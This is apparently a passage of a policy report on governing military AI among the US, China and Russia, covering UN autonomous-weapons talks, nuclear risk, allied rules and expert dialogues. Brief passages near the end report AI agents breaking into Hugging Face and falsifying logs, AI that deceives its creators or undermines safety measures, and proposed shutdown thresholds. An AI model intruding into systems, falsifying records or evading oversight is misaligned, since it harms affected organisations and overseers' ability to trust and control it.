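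The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes campaigners who called the mandate watered down. The campaigners' description fits the text better, because any single party can still block a binding result in 2028. But the parties have now agreed to produce an instrument, whereas before they had agreed only to discuss what one might contain.

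Unlike the United States and Russia, China has said for years that it would support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, and Løvold blames those two countries, not China, for weakening the text. However, the ban China has proposed is so narrow that such an agreement might restrict it very little.

### Why agreement fails

States do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A common definition is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The common definition also covers automatic naval missile defences, some of which contain no AI. In 2018 China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout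 the task, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, a drone that its operator can recall falls outside the definition, even if it selects its own targets.

Blinding lasers were easier to ban. In 1995 CCW parties prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army depended on them. Engineers could recognise the design, and armed forces gave up little. By contrast, autonomy is valuable in combat, especially when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, because the drone can still complete its attack. An army that gave up this ability might lose many more drones than its enemy. Armies also want AI for its speed. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, during the airstrikes on Iran in early 2026. Russia's claim that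 AI can reduce errors may be true of some systems, but armies would want them for these advantages anyway.

Consensus then lets the state with the most to lose from a rule decide how strict it is. The Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Under majority voting, the 100 would have won, but the three opponents could have stayed out of the treaty. The United States, China and Russia did not join the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines or the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, both of which other governments negotiated outside the CCW.

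States disagree about whether existing law is enough to govern military AI. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to all weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The United States has long argued at the Geneva talks that states should concentrate on applying this law well, and Russia also sees no need for a new treaty.

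In a hypothetical attack, a commander releases a drone to search 50 square kilometres for armoured vehicles over six hours. The area is empty at first, but refugees arrive in the third hour, and the drone attacks a vehicle beside them. Existing law requires the commander to have taken feasible precautions, but it sets no maximum area or duration for the search and does not specify how often someone must check the area again. A treaty could set such limits. Those who think existing law is enough would reply that the right limits differ between a desert and a city, and that commanders and military lawyers are better placed to set them.

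### A treaty or voluntary practice

The American reversal is a good argument for a treaty. Between 2023 and 2026 Washington launched the Political Declaration, endorsed the texts at The Hague and Seoul, refused to sign in A Coruña, and changed its vote at the United Nations on both autonomous weapons and military AI. It could do this without the formal withdrawal that a treaty would require. States could also write a treaty's rules into criminal law and export controls. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, and voluntary practices by militaries do little to prevent that.

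Treaties can fail too. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the ban on anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian invasion and Russia had never accepted the ban. A country on Russia's border would face similar pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous drones. A treaty would also be as hard to verify as the Lima and Shenzhen pledges.

States can adopt voluntary practices before they agree on a definition, and armed forces can revise them as the technology changes. But these practices work best among states that already trust one another, and the Political Declaration does not include China and Russia, the two rivals whose behaviour most worries the United States.

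A treaty's effect on the risk of escalation between the major powers would depend on what it bans. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would protect civilians and soldiers, but it would not stop an autonomous boat from firing on a warship near Taiwan. The ban on unpredictable weapons and limits on where others may operate are more relevant to that case. An agreement on how uncrewed vessels behave near another fleet, like the one modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, would address it more directly and need far fewer signatures. States could pursue both, although officials who oppose a treaty may cite voluntary practice as a reason to delay one.

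### Turning a norm into tests and orders

One way governments apply general rules to their armed forces is by reviewing new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but its armed forces review new weapons under their own rules. Few governments publish anything about their reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are.

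The declaration's measure on switching off a misbehaving system shows how this can work. Engineers first turn it into a requirement, for example that a drone boat must stop within ten seconds of an order. They also decide what the boat should do if jamming blocks the order, which might be to hold fire and leave the area after 30 seconds without contact. Testers then jam the link and check that the boat responds as programmed. Lawyers use the results to decide whether the weapon is lawful and under what conditions. The navy writes those conditions into its doctrine, so that a captain knows, for instance, not to launch the boat near merchant shipping.

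Even a simple testing rule can take a lot of work to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a boat misidentifies no more than one vessel in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake (0.999^3,000 is about 5%). The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. A software update may require repeating much of the testing, so an armed force that updates its weapons every week needs a rule for which changes require a new review.

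Practice can also come first and create the norm. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 revision requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain weapons both before development and before use in the field. Similar ideas about testing, senior oversight and deactivation then appeared in the Political Declaration. Allies have a practical reason to adopt such procedures because their forces may have to operate beside American systems.

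Bottom-up practice becomes customary international law only if it is widespread and governments follow it because they believe the law requires them to. Testing that a government describes as its own policy does not meet the second condition. Russia's complaint about "responsible use" also suggests that some militaries that need these procedures will not adopt them if they are presented as American. Chinese and Russian engineers may already test for lost communications links and false targets for their own reasons, so comparing particular tests could be easier than asking Moscow or Beijing to endorse the declaration.

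### Rival institutions

China and the United States have each started a wider grouping on AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its likely headquarters. Beijing presented it as a way to coordinate AI governance and give developing countries better access to the technology. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and computing power among trusted partners. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026.

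Neither grouping was set up to regulate weapons, and states did not vote along group lines on military AI in 2025. Of the first seven states named as Pax Silica members, only the United States and Israel voted against the military AI resolution, which South Korea had helped to write. Russia also voted against it. The main division was between a few states that want to avoid limits on their military use of AI and almost all the others.

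States divide more along the lines of the two groupings over civilian AI. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The Russian outlet CNews reports that the draft excludes military uses and calls for wider access to AI and an end to its monopolisation by a few companies and states. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation.

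This split could still affect military rules if membership of one grouping comes to mean buying that side's systems and using its technical standards. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has bought armed drones from China and belongs to Pax Silica. If Chinese and American suppliers define or test "human approval" differently, the country's drones could behave differently even when its officers follow the same rule. A shared test would help even if China and the United States never joined the same organisation.

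## Russia and America's allies

The Lima statement, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI and the incident channel involve only the United States and China. They leave out Russia, which has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, and America's allies, some of whose forces face Chinese or Russian forces every day. An AI failure in Russia or in an allied navy could start a crisis that none of these arrangements covers.

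### The three-way summit in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump met Xi and Putin together for about an hour and a half, after meeting each of them separately. The leaders of the three countries had never met as a group. The first three of the four points in their joint declaration, printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials before international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The declaration gives no date or agenda for the dialogue and does not mention AI.

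*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments agree on the text, publishing versions that differ mainly in the order of the names. But the sentence on nuclear war has a poor record. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the same three nuclear powers, along with Britain and France, endorsed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

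AI did come up in the meeting, at least by Putin's account. He told reporters that everyone had broadly agreed to pay attention to some uses of AI so that they would not threaten security, the Russian agency Prime reports. He did not name the uses. Trump spoke publicly of discussing AI with Xi, and earlier that day he had warned that tighter rules could "stifle" the industry, according to Outlook India's *What Did Trump Discuss With Xi And Putin Before Trilateral Talks?*

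Xi made the most practical proposal. TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges* quotes him as calling for regular high-level meetings of the three countries and for "mechanisms for crisis communication and crisis prevention". He also asked the three countries to respect one another's red lines and consult in advance on sensitive matters, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda, a Russian newspaper. The declaration adopted none of this. An analysis in the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, summarised by the Lebanese outlet Lebanon24, urges Washington and Moscow to test Xi's offer by proposing emergency lines and regular trial calls. This test would be useful because China has a record of leaving calls unanswered, and it would require little effort.

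Beijing may also have shifted its position on nuclear talks. It held one round with Washington in November 2023 and then declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen it accepted a three-way dialogue, and the Arms Control Association notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese were still asking him to give up 2,000 weapons, so Xi may have left the condition out of his speech without dropping it.

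Little has followed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised coordination at working level. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told the news agency Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with Washington alone or among the three countries. According to the Russian outlet Life.ru, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said five days later that diplomats would keep working on the summit's topics, but the three governments had scheduled no joint consultations.

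### What Russia says about AI and nuclear weapons

Ryabkov also said that nuclear risks cannot be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, and that new military technologies make a purely nuclear approach too narrow. That position would allow AI onto the agenda, but it would also let Moscow refuse to discuss AI until Washington discusses missile defence or long-range conventional weapons. The Soviet Union took a similar approach in 1962, when it offered a hotline only as part of a disarmament package, but it accepted the hotline on its own after the Cuban missile crisis.

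Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, so Russia could endorse the Lima statement's sentence on nuclear command without changing that doctrine. But the doctrine also lists "reliable" information about a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use, without explaining what makes information reliable. An AI system that sorts radar and satellite signals could influence whether a warning is judged reliable long before the president makes a decision. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack has killed the leadership. Accounts of the original design describe officers in a bunker who had to take the last step, but outsiders do not know how much of today's version is automatic.

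Russia accepts some human control over conventional weapons too. In papers for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it has said that a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change a weapon's mode or shut it down. The higher-level system could itself be a computer, so this wording does not guarantee human control. Russia also wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

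Moscow objects more clearly to other governments defining human control and checking whether Russia complies than to human control itself, so its votes against UN resolutions on military AI do not show that it rejects the principle. Some Russian specialists also dislike the idea of leaders handling the subject. Before the summit, Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Moscow institute IMEMO, told Lenta.ru that it would be inadvisable for the three presidents to discuss AI in critical weapons systems there.

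Putin presents his country as a leader in AI. At his press conference in Shenzhen he claimed "global" advantages for Russia, and the state broadcaster Vesti quotes him naming its energy supply and home-grown technology. Russia has plenty of energy but no frontier model. The claim makes more sense as a bid to be included in negotiations, and it suggests that Putin would resist any arrangement that treated Russia as having no AI capabilities to limit.

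### How the war in Ukraine changes Russia's incentives

In Ukraine, where jamming is common, drones that can steer themselves to a target have a large advantage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from about seven to fewer than two. Russian forces face the same jamming, so a rule requiring a pilot's approval up to the moment of impact could make them use several times as many drones for each hit.

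Russia now uses AI for more than steering drones. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets with software running on a small Nvidia computer. Ukraine is Russia's enemy, but it based the description on captured drones. A computer of that size has almost nothing in common with the data centres that train frontier models, so a US–China limit on the largest training runs would not affect Russia's battlefield AI.

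The war also makes Russia value future cooperation less. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint benefits a state when it cares enough about later rounds. A Russian commander who expects to lose ground this month cares much more about the current round, and his opponent is automating too. Moscow is unlikely to accept limits on these drones while the fighting continues, whatever it might agree to afterwards.

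But the war has given Russian engineers more experience than almost anyone else with how such systems fail, including which decoys fool them, how snow or smoke affects their cameras, and how often they choose the wrong vehicle. If practitioners from the three countries ever compare failures, the Russians will have a lot to contribute, but also good reason to keep it secret.

### What ended with New START

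New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total, according to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), from Spain's public broadcaster RTVE. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Trump administration called it obsolete because it did not include China.

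The treaty also required the two sides to exchange lists of their missiles, bombers and bases twice a year, and to notify each other when these weapons moved or changed status. Each could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and made 328 inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The exchanges had already broken down when the treaty expired. Its expiry ended the legal limits and any obligation to restart the exchanges.

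All this would have helped officers check software's output, although none of it covered software itself. For example, an American program that analyses satellite images might report that 12 Russian mobile launchers have left their base. Under the treaty, analysts could compare this with Russia's declarations and notices, which might show that the launchers had been moved for maintenance. Inspectors' counts could also show how often the program made mistakes. Without those counts, analysts have to check one estimate against another, and an error is more likely to go unnoticed until a crisis.

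A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. RTVE therefore overstates the case when it describes the two countries as having no nuclear safeguards left. Moscow also offered to keep to New START's main limits if Washington did the same. The limits would not have applied to China, which welcomed the offer in a joint statement with Russia, according to TASS.

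### Why three parties are harder than two

Each of the three countries has to consider that the other two might combine against it. Suppose the United States wants as many deployed warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China together. If Russia has 1,550 and China has 1,000, the United States wants 2,550. Russia then wants 3,550, the United States wants 4,550, and so on. The two demands cannot both be met as long as China has any warheads. A state that only wants enough weapons to retaliate after an attack can stop much earlier, but it needs to be confident that enough of them would survive. AI that could find hidden launchers would weaken that confidence.

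Trust is also harder to build with two rivals. In the second of the two games set out earlier, where mutual restraint is everyone's best outcome, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above one half. When there are two rivals, one that races may be enough to spoil the result. If each holds back with probability *p*, independently of the other, both do so with probability *p*², which exceeds one half only if *p* is above about 71%. If Moscow and Beijing always acted together, the threshold would return to 50%. Washington worries about their closeness, but in this respect it would make an agreement easier.

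China and Russia do not always act together, and a bilateral deal can push them apart. China accepted the Lima statement on nuclear decisions, although Russia had opposed similar language. Some in Washington may see a chance to divide the two, though *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, an Associated Press report in the Brandon Sun, suggests that this would be difficult because Xi's relationship with Putin rests on deeper common interests than his relationship with Trump. An attempt could also spoil the AI talks, because Beijing would have a reason to keep an incident channel weak if it thought the channel was meant to isolate Moscow.

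The three also hold different ranks in different fields, so the same kind of limit suits different states.

| Limit | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeze nuclear arsenals at their present size** | Keeps its lead over China | Stays far behind | Keeps its lead over China |
| **Freeze frontier AI at its present level** | Keeps its lead | Stays some months behind | Stays without a frontier developer |
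| **Require human approval for every drone strike** | Gives up speed it wants | Gives up speed it wants | Gives up a method it uses in Ukraine |

China has consistently rejected three-way cuts in nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* notes. Russia could make the same argument about frontier AI.

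Measures that do not depend on rank avoid this problem. Notice of a missile launch is useful to a state with 600 warheads or 5,000. The United States and Russia already have a launch notification agreement, and Russia and China signed their own in 2009. The United States and China have no equivalent, although Beijing gave Washington some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024. An agreement between them would be an easier first task for the new dialogue than any limit on AI. The offices that handle launch notices could later send notices about AI failures that affect warning systems.

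### An early plan for all three powers

In their 2019 CSET paper *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, Imbrie and Kania looked for AI safety measures that the United States, China and Russia could all accept. The measures were meant to correct misperceptions, make policies and capabilities more transparent, and help prevent inadvertent escalation. Imbrie and Kania worried most that armed forces would rush unreliable systems into service to gain an advantage. One of their examples was Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian underwater drone that would navigate by itself and that Moscow reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. Putin announced a test of it in October 2025.

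The United States and China have since tried all these kinds of measures. Their officials compared views of AI risk in Geneva in 2024, their presidents agreed on a limit in Lima, and the incident channel is meant to stop misunderstandings from growing. Russia took part in none of them. The United States and Russia held three rounds of talks on strategic stability under Biden and set up a working group that could have discussed AI, but the United States broke off the talks after the invasion of Ukraine. All three powers attend the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but those talks include more than 100 parties and have no procedure for handling a crisis.

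In 2019, Imbrie and Kania raised a general concern that safety cooperation might also improve a rival's weapons. In Ukraine today, a method that stopped Russian drones from mistaking tractors for tanks would spare some civilians, but it would also help Russia destroy more Ukrainian tanks.

### How an ally could draw in the United States

Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, treats an attack by one member of an alliance as an attack by the whole alliance, and an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack. It lists a massive launch of drones across Russia's border among the events that could lead to nuclear use. On paper, Russia could hold the United States responsible for a drone attack even if no American controlled the drones.

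Ukraine, an American partner but not a treaty ally, has come closest to testing this doctrine. On 1 June 2025 it launched drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service later said that drones that lost their signal had switched to AI and followed a planned route. The White House said Trump had not known in advance. Russia answered with conventional weapons, so the doctrine did not automatically trigger a nuclear response. But Russian leaders had to decide whether to believe that Washington was uninvolved, and Russia and the United States had no channel for communicating about AI incidents.

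If an incident involved a treaty ally, the United States would also have to decide whether to fight. Suppose a Japanese autonomous boat rams a Chinese coastguard ship near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Washington has said that its defence treaty with Japan covers the islands. Beijing asks through the incident channel whether the boat malfunctioned. American officials do not know, so they ask Japanese officials, who have to ask the navy and perhaps the manufacturer. Meanwhile, Beijing may take Washington's silence as support for the attack. Japan and China have had their own defence hotline since 2023, which would be faster if both sides answered. Their relations have deteriorated since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in 2025 that Japan might deploy its forces if a Chinese move on Taiwan threatened Japanese territory. Japan also has to watch Russia. According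 to Financial Express, Japan and Taiwan both reported incursions by Russian military aircraft in the week of the summit.

The decision could be even faster on the Korean peninsula. South Korea plans to strike North Korean missiles first if it sees that a launch is imminent, and AI that detects preparations sooner would make such a strike more practical. A false detection could start a war involving the 28,500 American troops in South Korea, and North Korea has defence treaties with both China and Russia. South Korea, Japan and the United States have shared missile warning data in real time since December 2023, which gives each a way to check the others' warnings. But if all three used similar software, it might make the same mistake in each country, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

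### What the allies do about it

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO has a board to turn the principles into practical standards, but each member remains responsible for its own weapons. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of the American Maven system for its military command. Sharing a system makes it easier for allies to work together, but an error in it can affect all of them.

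Britain promised in 2022 to keep human political control over its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI, and since 2024 each British defence organisation has had to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in 2025 that sort AI-equipped weapons by risk, require legal and technical reviews of the riskier ones, and rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons. South Korea has worked mainly through the REAIM summits, and its general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts defence.

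These rules mostly cover buying, testing and supervising weapons. They largely leave open whom an ally should call when a weapon has gone wrong near Chinese or Russian forces. Allies could start with older agreements, such as the incidents-at-sea agreements that Britain, Japan and South Korea each signed with Moscow between 1986 and 1994. Their navies could propose a short annex on uncrewed vessels, with a contact for urgent questions, without waiting for Washington to negotiate. Japan could do the same with China through their defence hotline.

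### Decisions made without the allies

European leaders met in Berlin on the day of the Shenzhen summit to show support for Ukraine. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "a Yalta format will not bring peace", referring to the 1945 conference at which the American, Soviet and British leaders helped shape postwar Europe. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said in The Korea Times that the big powers were dictating while small ones suffered. Financial Express reports similar fears among smaller Asia-Pacific countries. These complaints were about Ukraine, international courts and regional security. But the Shenzhen declaration reduced a five-power nuclear statement to a three-power one, leaving out Britain and France, and an AI agreement could also exclude them.

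Besides their complaint about status, the allies have the practical objection that a bilateral deal could shift danger onto them. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators considered removing medium-range missiles from Europe while letting Moscow keep some in Asia. Japan objected that this would protect Europeans but leave Japan exposed, and the 1987 treaty banned the missiles everywhere. A US–China rule that kept autonomous boats away from American ships could have a similar flaw if China sent the boats towards Japanese or Philippine ships instead.

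Allies cannot approve every message during a crisis, because a warning about a runaway agent may be useful for only a few hours. Washington could instead consult them on the rules in advance, include their forces in any limits on where autonomous systems may go, and copy them on notices that affect them. In return, allies would have to tell Washington quickly when their own systems fail.

### Whether to talk to Russia before the war ends

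Those who would exclude Russia until the war ends argue that talks reward the invasion. Eyal thinks Putin "gained credibility and escape from pariah status" in Shenzhen, and Charles Schumer, the leading Democrat in the US Senate, called the summit a betrayal. Russia's suspension of New START also gives them reason to doubt that it would keep a new agreement. Russia is also using AI to select targets in Ukraine, so it gains something from every technical exchange.

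The argument for talking now is that the war itself raises the risk. Russian warning crews watch for drones and missiles every night, and New START's notifications have stopped. Washington signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 while Moscow was arming North Vietnam against American troops. In March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a line to avoid accidental clashes. Neither step implied approval of what the other side was doing. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the statement on nuclear war "positive" but asked for disarmament diplomacy to follow it. According to the Associated Press, he said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

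The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a duty officer's phone line would give Putin almost none of the prestige of a presidential summit. Launch notices and warnings about runaway software protect Americans and Europeans even if Russia is acting in bad faith elsewhere, as long as officers check each message before relying on it. Methods for making weapons more reliable are riskier to share, because Russia could immediately use them in Ukraine. Washington should therefore seek the notices and warnings now, brief its allies on them, and withhold the methods at least until the fighting stops. Russia could still refuse, and if Ryabkov insists on treating AI as one part of a much larger negotiation, even a phone line may have to wait.

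## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

Experts can often keep meeting when their governments will not. Diplomats call such talks Track II when the participants do not negotiate for their governments, and Track 1.5 when officials also attend. Two long-running series bring American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI, one for security specialists and one mainly for computer scientists.

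### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, counts twelve rounds with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, fund the talks, so neither government can end them by cutting a budget, although Beijing could still tell its experts not to attend. The American delegates include Colin Kahl, who headed the Pentagon's policy office under Biden.

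In August 2024, the delegates published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. They also publish collections of essays in which one delegate proposes an approach and others from both countries reply under their own names. This lets readers see disagreements that a joint statement would leave out.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson divides an AI-driven military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. She distinguishes governance regimes, which make such a crisis less likely, from preparedness regimes, which limit the harm if one occurs.

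Suppose China holds an exercise with armed drones near Taiwan, and the software in one drone misidentifies an American patrol boat as a target. The drone attacks, three sailors die, and the American commander has to decide whether to fire back. Under a governance regime, China might have announced the exercise in advance, and the boat could have kept away. Under a preparedness regime, the two sides would have agreed how to report that an AI-enabled weapon has done something unintended. That would not save the three sailors, but a quick message that China had grounded the other drones might persuade the commander to wait. Kahl suggests both measures in his reply to Sisson. In her terms, the Lima statement belongs to governance and the incident channel mostly to preparedness.

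Governments cannot deal with every possible failure at once, so Sisson compares ways to rank them. The usual method multiplies a failure's probability by the seriousness of its effects. For example, if a drone error has a 20% chance of killing 50 people in a given year, its expected toll is ten deaths. A false missile warning that would kill a million people is a greater risk only if its annual probability is above one in 100,000. Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate such probabilities. Governments could instead count the foreseeable ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua prefers the latter approach, while watching for sudden advances elsewhere.

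Sun also wants detailed logs of cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected, which is bottom-up risk management. Kahl's list includes a more top-down idea, a mutual promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control.

A second collection deals with criminals and terrorists. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common restrictions on what models will help with, so that a group refused by an American model cannot turn to a Chinese one. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse models, and to set up emergency lines. His colleague Michael O'Hanlon doubts this will be enough unless the major powers also stop using advanced technology against one another. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese delegate, argues that the two countries cannot contain such an easily spread technology alone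 and should involve others.

All such talks could leak useful knowledge. Kahl points out that the openness needed to build confidence might expose weaknesses or help spies. He suggests exchanging testing principles and descriptions of procedures, but not code. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Chinese experts presumably learn the same about the United States. A glossary reveals almost nothing, but if the two armed forces exchanged error logs like those Sun describes, each would learn how to fool the other's weapons.

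### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (both Tsinghua) convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, as has Geoffrey Hinton, who joined at the second meeting. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the series. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, signatories have also included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and staff of Anthropic, ByteDance and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

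| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| **Oxford, October 2023** | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| **Beijing, March 2024** | "Red lines" that AI developers must not cross |
| **Venice, September 2024** | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
| **Shanghai, July 2025** | Verifiable limits on what AI systems may do, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

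China Focus also lists a fifth meeting, in London.

The Beijing red lines rule out AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks, according to the organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On a plain reading, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and falsified logs crossed at least one of these lines. But the statement bound no company or government, so crossing a line had no consequences under it.

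IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes that experts set an early-warning threshold below each red line. For self-copying, the threshold might be a model's ability to copy itself to another server with human help, and the red line its ability to do so alone. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. A government could stop further training until independent experts approved the argument. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model and shut it down if it operated outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

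The statement also calls for each state to create an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and for these authorities to prepare a joint plan for severe ones. The American–Chinese incident channel still lacks such domestic bodies. The scientists offer less guidance on how governments should decide what counts as convincing evidence. Engineers can calculate how much load a bridge will bear, but there is no comparable theory for predicting whether a model will deceive its developers.

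The Shanghai statement is more urgent than earlier ones, which treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. It says that some existing systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the statement as evidence of growing agreement among leading Chinese and international experts. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, is not a neutral judge, because its chief executive signed the statement. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and scientists who think these dangers are exaggerated have little reason to attend.

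### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for common ground beyond these expert circles. The team collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, official standards, draft laws and company papers. Researchers read each line in the original language and marked 430 passages that discussed a particular risk or way of managing it. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved differences between their judgments by discussion.

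| Overlap | Risks | Ways to manage them |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Bias; failure in unusual conditions; systems that nobody can explain; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Evaluations; simulated attacks; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
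| **Weak** | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data and computing power; trial schemes |

The strongest agreement is on ordinary product safety, which has little to do with war. On more dangerous subjects, the two sides can use similar words for different concerns. The concern in American documents is how much an AI model would help someone build a chemical weapon beyond what the internet already offers. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated the subject as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography.

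The two sets of documents also come from different kinds of author. About 85% of the American passages are from the executive branch, many from a Biden order that Trump revoked in January 2025, while nearly half of the Chinese ones are from companies. The study therefore partly compares a former American government's policy with the views of Chinese firms. Siddiqui and his colleagues acknowledge the problem with the Biden order. They also acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. They did not measure how often different readers classified the same passage the same way. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, so he has an interest in finding topics for more dialogue.

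Even a perfect comparison of documents could not measure how willing the two countries are to cooperate. Both want to prevent the theft of advanced models, for example, but each may think the other is the most likely thief. Siddiqui and colleagues sensibly suggest that official talks on this subject focus on theft by non-state groups.

### How ideas reach officials

In China, experts usually influence the government by briefing officials directly or through institutes with government ties. After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. In July 2025, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and Chen Jining, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, but the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

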